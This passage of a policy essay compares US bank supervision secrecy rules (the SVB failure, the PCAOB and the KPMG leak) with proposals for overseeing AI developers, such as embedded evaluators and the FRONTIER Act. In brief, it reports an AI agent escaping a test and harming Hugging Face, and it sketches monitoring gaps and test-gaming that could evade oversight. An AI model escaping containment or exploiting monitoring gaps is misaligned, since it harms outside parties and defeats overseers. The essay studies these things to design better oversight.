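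A year later the share price collapses. A shareholder sues, claiming that the bank misled investors about its controls, and her lawyer demands the letter. The bank can't simply hand it over, even if it wants to. It must promptly tell the Fed's general counsel about the demand, explain the Fed's procedure to the lawyer and inform the court.

The lawyer can then apply to the Fed for the document. She has to describe it narrowly, explain why it matters to her case and why she can't get equivalent evidence elsewhere, and promise to seek a protective order. If the Fed's general counsel refuses, she can ask a federal court to order disclosure, and the Fed can appear and object. The judge might order the bank to produce the factual passages, such as the statement that nobody had tested the model, but withhold the examiners' opinion of the bank's managers.

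She can also demand the bank's own records, including the model's files and engineers' emails, minus any passages that reveal CSI. These records may prove that the model was untested, but they may not prove that examiners had told the directors so, which could be the most important fact in a case about what the directors knew.

Other investors also get incomplete information. The bank can generally describe a weakness in its own words, and securities law may require it to, but it can't tell investors that its supervisor found the weakness and demanded a fix.

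### Candour, panic and accountability

Regulators give two reasons for this secrecy. One is that it encourages candour. The OCC argues that examiners would soften their criticism, and banks would be wary of sharing information openly, if they expected the public to read it. Examiners can demand any record, but they need to know which ones to ask for, and they often depend on bank staff to volunteer a problem.

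The other reason for secrecy is the risk of panic. A bank lends out or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so it can fail if too many of them ask for it back at once. The OCC warns that disclosure could drive away customers and lead to a run. A published letter criticising a bank's liquidity could therefore cause the failure it was meant to prevent. This is a strong reason to keep current findings secret, but a much weaker one for problems the bank fixed years ago.

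Critics object that secrecy hides a bank's failings from the shareholders and uninsured depositors who will lose money if it collapses. It also hides the regulator's failings, because the bank can't publicly quote an examiner's letter to show that the examiner ignored a danger or made unreasonable demands. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has linked changes to the CSI rules to the risk of "supervisory abuse", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

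The OCC accepts much of this criticism. It wrote in August 2026 that the current framework "generally over prioritizes confidentiality" and gives too little weight to the transparency needed to hold the agency accountable.

Deciding what to keep secret is harder. In 2019, when the Fed was consulting on its current rule, one commenter proposed keeping secret only information that the public would be unlikely to evaluate or understand properly. The Fed replied in 2020 that nobody could measure that objectively. It prefers to publish general guidance and a twice-yearly report on themes from its examinations, without naming banks.

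### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers had withdrawn $42 billion the day before and had asked for about $100 billion more.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew that it was badly run before it failed. In November 2021, examiners issued six findings about its ability to meet sudden withdrawals. In 2022, they criticised its board and risk management and lowered its ratings. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

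Examiners were slower to act on the most serious danger. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower the related rating when the bank collapsed.

The Fed, California's bank regulator and the bank's own leaders knew about these criticisms, but depositors and ordinary shareholders did not. The bank's public accounts did show that its long-term bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its entire equity of $16 billion. The secrecy rules hid the supervisors' low opinion of the managers and how long problems had gone uncorrected, but not the losses.

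Seven weeks after the failure, the Fed published a review of its own conduct, along with confidential letters and examination reports. Fortune (2023) reported that the review blamed poor management, weakened regulations and lax oversight by the Fed's staff. Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency."

Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, draws a different lesson. She argues in *Modernizing financial regulation* that supervisors lost sight of material financial risks, and that "more findings do not equal better supervision." The two accounts are partly compatible, since examiners could have written too many minor findings and also failed to enforce the important ones. A June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) points instead to an earlier official's effort to change the Fed's supervisory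 culture, and cites the Fed's review as confirming that the effort had an effect.

The Fed has since commissioned another review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first as the work of internal staff with limited time and scope. Bowman named the consultancy Starling as the outside reviewer, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. According to another letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Starling had reportedly asked by July 2026 to extend its contract to January 2027, partly because it had struggled to speak with former officials.

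No one can know whether publishing the findings earlier would have saved the bank. Publicity in November 2021 might have forced its managers to prepare for withdrawals, or might have started the run sooner. The stronger criticism is that secrecy protected the supervisors from pressure. Outsiders couldn't ask why so many problems remained open, because the Fed's published totals covered whole groups of banks and didn't show that one bank had far more than its peers. After the failure, the Fed decided which of its own files to release. It released some very unflattering ones, but the public shouldn't have to rely on an agency to volunteer files that embarrass it.

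### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Fed published principles instructing its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. It has also started publishing supervisory manuals that it used to keep confidential and is reviewing its definition of CSI, according to Starling. In January 2026, Bowman announced a review of the rules on sharing CSI, partly so that banks could coordinate better against fraud.

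The FDIC and the OCC have gone further and proposed rules that would let banks share CSI with more recipients without asking first. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) calls this a significant departure. The FDIC currently requires approval for almost any disclosure by a bank, although it routinely grants many types of request, according to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026). Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026.

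| | Fed (rule in force) | FDIC (proposal) | OCC (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service providers | Written contract and promise of secrecy; the bank keeps a record | Confidentiality agreement that the FDIC can enforce | Confidentiality agreement that the OCC can enforce; US companies only; the bank keeps a log |
| Possible merger partners | Only with approval | Some, under a confidentiality agreement | Those in good-faith talks, under a confidentiality agreement and up to a limit of three |
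| Candidates for senior executive posts | Only with approval | After a job offer | One at a time for each post, with the board's consent |
| Records more than 25 years old | No general release | Most restrictions removed | Released on request unless the OCC has good cause to withhold them |

The confidentiality agreements are the best part of these proposals. Each would name the regulator as a beneficiary with the right to sue. If a consultant leaked an examination report, the regulator could sue even if the bank preferred to keep quiet. The OCC would also require notice of any violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

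The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has proposed removing the reference to criminal penalties from its rule. It thinks the reference has discouraged lawful sharing. The Justice Department could still prosecute. The OCC would also let trade associations and non-profits receive anonymised confidential supervisory information for research or advocacy, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*.

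These changes would help banks more than the public, because most of the new recipients are business partners who must keep the information secret. Outsiders would mainly gain access to records that are at least 25 years old. If the Fed adopted the same limit, its November 2021 findings on Silicon Valley Bank would not become available until 2046. Senator Bill Hagerty has also asked the agencies to let banks show CSI to members of Congress in confidence, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. His proposal would do more for accountability, because Congress can question the regulators and change the law.

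Regulators are also trying to protect the files better. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had accessed staff emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. In July 2026 the three agencies said they would limit how they send and store such information and use alternatives such as reading it at the bank (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They also promised to tell banks about material breaches of CSI within 72 hours of discovering them, unless the law prevents it. Banks have 36 hours to report a serious breach to their regulators. The banks' deadline is a binding rule, while the regulators' is in a memo that nobody can enforce (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

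Other changes affect what examiners write down. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far they look back (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners may spend less time on trivial paperwork as a result. But poor governance often shows up before financial losses do, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, and an examiner who waits for a material financial risk may write the warning too late.

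## Would the bank model work for AI developers?

The legal rules for bank supervision address most of the worries that lead AI developers to withhold files. A government supervisor of AI could use nearly all of these rules, but the private evaluators who do most of the outside oversight today could use far fewer. Copying the rules in full could also stop those evaluators from publishing findings that the public can now read.

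### Six features and the barriers they would remove

| Feature of bank supervision | Barrier it would remove for AI | Does it need a statute? | Could a private evaluator use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access | The developer's power to refuse or to narrow the questions | Yes | Only if a law makes developers hire one, as Illinois will from 2028 |
| The regulator owns its findings | The developer's veto over conclusions | Yes for a public body, which needs legal authority to make the rule | Yes, if the contract gives it ownership of its report |
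| Sharing only with listed recipients | Much of the worry about trade secrets | Only to bind people who haven't signed anything | Yes, and this is the easiest feature to copy |
| Exemption from records requests | The fear of FOIA | Yes | It rarely needs one, because FOIA doesn't cover its own files |
| No loss of legal privilege | The fear that plaintiffs will get the lawyers' advice | Yes | No, and banks don't have it for their private auditors either |
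| Penalties for leaks | Part of the fear of leaks | Yes for official fines, bans and prison | Only damages, or payments agreed in advance |

Of the bank model's features, compulsory access would make the biggest difference. The investigators who visited OpenAI in August had to keep to seven agreed questions, whereas a bank examiner could have added more during the visit. Compulsion would also help with secrets that belong to other companies, because confidentiality agreements usually let a company hand over whatever the law requires.

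A general right to inspect also avoids arguments about definitions. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger California's duty to report incidents, because the state defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A supervisor that could read any incident file wouldn't have to wait for an incident that met the definition.

Ownership of the findings can help or hurt the public, depending on the owner. If a contract gave the evaluator ownership of its report, the developer could ask for cuts but couldn't block publication. When the Federal Reserve owns a report, the bank can't publish it even to clear its name.

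Developers have most to gain from a statute that preserves legal privilege when they share information with overseers, because no contract can provide that protection. The public would lose little, since plaintiffs normally can't obtain a developer's legal advice anyway. But the statute would protect less than developers may hope, because most safety reports were never privileged.

### Where the comparison breaks down

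Unlike banks, AI developers can choose their examiners, limit their questions and ask them to leave. They can also give less access than they publicly promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says that it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which requires less than Altman pledged.

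A bank examiner who finds weak controls can demand repairs and threaten a penalty, so she does not need to publicize the problem. An evaluator who finds weak monitoring at an AI developer can only tell the company and, if the contract allows it, the public. If a rule barred public disclosure, the developer could ignore her findings. Adopting the bank model's secrecy without giving evaluators an examiner's powers would therefore leave AI developers under less pressure than they are now.

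The main reason for bank secrecy, the risk of a run, is also weaker for AI. After bad news about a model, its developer might lose customers or see its share price fall, but the news wouldn't make the model more dangerous. The closest parallel to causing a bank run is publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw, which could help someone exploit it. That danger ends when the developer repairs the flaw.

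People outside the company also have more at stake with an AI developer than with a bank. Deposit insurance covers most of a bank's ordinary customers, while an AI agent that escapes a test can harm a company that never dealt with the developer, as happened to Hugging Face. A warning can prompt other developers to look for the same fault and lawmakers to act, though it may not help such victims directly, since they can't switch off someone else's model.

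The rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) could suppress warnings that now reach the public, such as METR's October criticism of Anthropic's risk report. If METR had been working for a supervisor with the Federal Reserve's rules, that criticism would have belonged to the supervisor, and neither METR nor Anthropic could have released it without permission. A company's ordinary business records aren't CSI, so Anthropic could still have published its risk report, and the public would have read the company's favourable account of itself without METR's criticism.

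Candour, the other reason for bank secrecy, matters for AI too. But a supervisor with legal powers wouldn't depend on developers' goodwill as METR does, so it could risk publishing more. It could protect engineers by withholding their names and interview notes while publishing its conclusions.

Evaluators want to work inside the company and report publicly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and many depend on the company's own procedures. These are good reasons to have something like a resident bank examiner. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers'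 specific safety claims and publish the results, which CSI rules would forbid.

### The audit inspectors and the KPMG leak

Financial auditing offers a middle course between bank secrecy and full publication. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The board inspects the largest firms every year and divides each report into two parts:

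- **Faulty audits:** the board publishes its account of them, without naming the companies whose accounts the firm audited.
- **Weaknesses in the firm's quality controls:** the board keeps these secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed them to its satisfaction.

The law also exempts inspection material from FOIA and from discovery in lawsuits. This protection is stronger than the bank examination privilege, which a judge can override.

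The 12-month rule gives firms a reason to repair their faults, which bank secrecy doesn't. But the board can take years to publish its findings. It first published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms in October 2011, when it released findings about Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. Findings published that late would be useless in AI, where a developer may replace its best model several times in a year. The public also never learns about a serious weakness that the firm fixed within 12 months.

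The board failed to keep its inspection plans secret from KPMG. The firm had been doing poorly in inspections, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Brian Sweet brought the first list when he left the board to join KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board, leaked later ones while hoping for a job at the firm. KPMG's staff then rechecked the chosen audits before the inspectors examined them.

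KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating by its staff on training tests. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. But an appeals court ruled in 2022 that a health agency's confidential plans weren't property. Prosecutors accepted that the same reasoning applied to the inspection lists, and a court threw out the convictions in 2023.

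Besides the leaks of developers' secrets that developers worry about, an overseer's plans can leak to the firm it inspects. KPMG obtained its overseer's confidential list of audits due for inspection and used it to prepare. An AI developer could do the same if it knew which transcripts an evaluator would read or which test questions it would ask. A law on AI supervision should therefore protect the supervisor's plans as well as the developer's files. It should also make misuse of inspection information an offence in itself, so that prosecutors don't have to argue that an inspection list is property.

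The other weak point was that examiners could take jobs at the banks they supervised. This may be a bigger problem in AI, where developers can pay far more than a non-profit evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

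The same paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would check the auditors' work, which nobody will do under the White House accord. Officials would also see fewer secrets than under direct supervision, because inspectors would mainly read the auditors' files.

Inspecting auditors doesn't guarantee good audits, though. After two decades of inspections, PCAOB staff still found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. The overall rate is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick riskier audits. Clients also still choose and pay their auditors, a weakness that an AI version would share unless someone else assigned the auditors.

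### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for a federal supervisor is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It was referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations".

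A developer would have to hire one of these verifiers if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. That is harder to judge than whether a developer follows its own framework, which is the only question under Illinois's law.

The government would also gain power over models. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each.

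The bill contains some of the six bank features and leaves out others.

| Bank feature | What the bill provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access | Verifiers see unredacted records, staff and systems; a refusal can cost $1 million a day | A quick way to settle what is "reasonably necessary" |
| Ownership of findings | The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time | The developer makes the cuts in the public version |
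| Limited sharing | Developers may impose narrowly tailored secrecy rules on verifiers; only officials who need an incident report may see it | Rules for state officials who receive copies |
| Exemption from records requests | Verifiers' reports and supporting material are exempt from FOIA | Incident reports are not |
| No loss of privilege | Nothing | A rule like the one for banks |
| Penalties for leaks | Possible loss of a verifier's licence | A specific offence, or fines for individuals |

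Two of the bill's rules are better than anything in METR's known contracts. The verifier delivers its report to the developer and officials at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording before officials see it. And if an official thinks the developer has cut too much from the public version, the Under Secretary can read the full text in private and must rule within 30 days. This would make it much harder for a developer to hide an embarrassing passage by calling it a trade secret.

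The gap in the FOIA exemption looks like an oversight. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include any loss of control of a model, with no exception for tests, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count. The reports could contain the most sensitive facts the government receives, yet only the ordinary FOIA exemptions would protect them. State attorneys general could also ask for copies of incident and verification reports, and their states' public-records laws would apply to those copies.

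The bill is also inconsistent about the simpler annual audit it requires of somewhat smaller developers. One clause gives officials access to the audit report as redacted by the developer. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form, which would include the same report.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It leaves unclear whether "new" covers existing laws. If it does, California's reporting rules and Illinois's audits could cease to apply before the federal duties begin. The government would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the largest developers might not need a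 verifier until the second half of 2028.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before early January. Democrats will then take control of both houses, and they have promised to make AI a priority. But an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### Amodei's plan and private certification

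Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require much of what his company has started doing voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the whole industry. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Amodei argues that voluntary measures can't be enough because a single company that refuses to take part could endanger everyone.

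This plan comes closer to resident bank examiners than the FRONTIER Act does, but it leaves the confidentiality rules open. According to Stanton, Amodei writes that developers should share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". The choice matters because FOIA and the rules on privilege treat evaluators and regulators differently. Amodei also wants a defined process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", so he evidently sees a danger in too much official secrecy.

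Anthropic's own lobbying has been less ambitious. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The November essay goes further than the draft as Hashim describes it, and Anthropic's support for a particular bill will show which position it holds.

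Academic proposals have mostly borrowed from certification and auditing rather than bank secrecy. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, should certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give them a strong reason to open their files and reduce their fear that a candid report will end up in court. However, people harmed by misuse would lose a possible source of compensation. A rule that protected only privileged documents would encourage candour with less harm to them.

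### A design that could work

A better system would take the bank examiner's access and legal protections, and replace permanent secrecy with a shorter version of the PCAOB's deadline:

1. Congress gives a supervisor the right to see any record at the largest developers and to place licensed evaluators inside them.
2. The supervisor assigns evaluators in rotation and pays them from a levy on developers, so that no developer picks its own.
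3. The most sensitive files stay on the developer's premises. Any copies that officials take are exempt from FOIA, and showing a file to the supervisor or its evaluators doesn't waive privilege.
4. The evaluator publishes its overall conclusions when it delivers its report, and nobody can veto them.
5. Details of a weakness stay secret until the developer repairs it, for at most 90 days. The evaluator then publishes everything except trade secrets and details that would still help an attacker.
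6. A neutral reviewer settles disputes over cuts within 30 days.
7. Misusing inspection information is a specific offence, and evaluators must wait a year before joining a developer they have examined.

The deadline has a precedent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, has long given companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses every AI agent that staff start from one internal tool. She reports this to the developer and the supervisor, and announces publicly that the monitoring has a serious gap. She doesn't name the tool, because someone could use it to avoid detection. The developer fixes the gap after 40 days. She checks the fix and publishes an account of what went wrong, which other developers can use to check their own systems. If the developer had done nothing, she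 would have published after 90 days, and the supervisor could have ordered the developer to stop using the tool long before then.

Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Publishing the details would also ease this trade-off, because the embedded evaluators would see the evidence first and the outside auditors could later check their reasoning.

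The most serious objection is that this design gives the government too much power over a few important companies. The supervisor could read every leading developer's secrets and decide who is fit to examine them. Officials could leak damaging findings about a company they disliked, or license only evaluators who were lenient with a company they favoured. This is plausible because the White House has refused to publish even its framework for evaluating models. The example of bank supervision is only slightly reassuring, because secrecy protected Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors from questions about how slowly they acted.

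The design reduces this danger by letting evaluators publish their conclusions without the supervisor's approval, so officials can't easily suppress a finding, and by keeping the most valuable files with the developer, so officials have less to leak. But a government could still license only friendly evaluators. Congress could give the licensing to a body less directly controlled by the White House, like the PCAOB, instead of to a Commerce Department official, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. A determined president might still control such a body through its appointments. The government can already take a model off the market with export controls, as Anthropic found in June, so the design would add to an existing power, though developers would still have reason to fear it.
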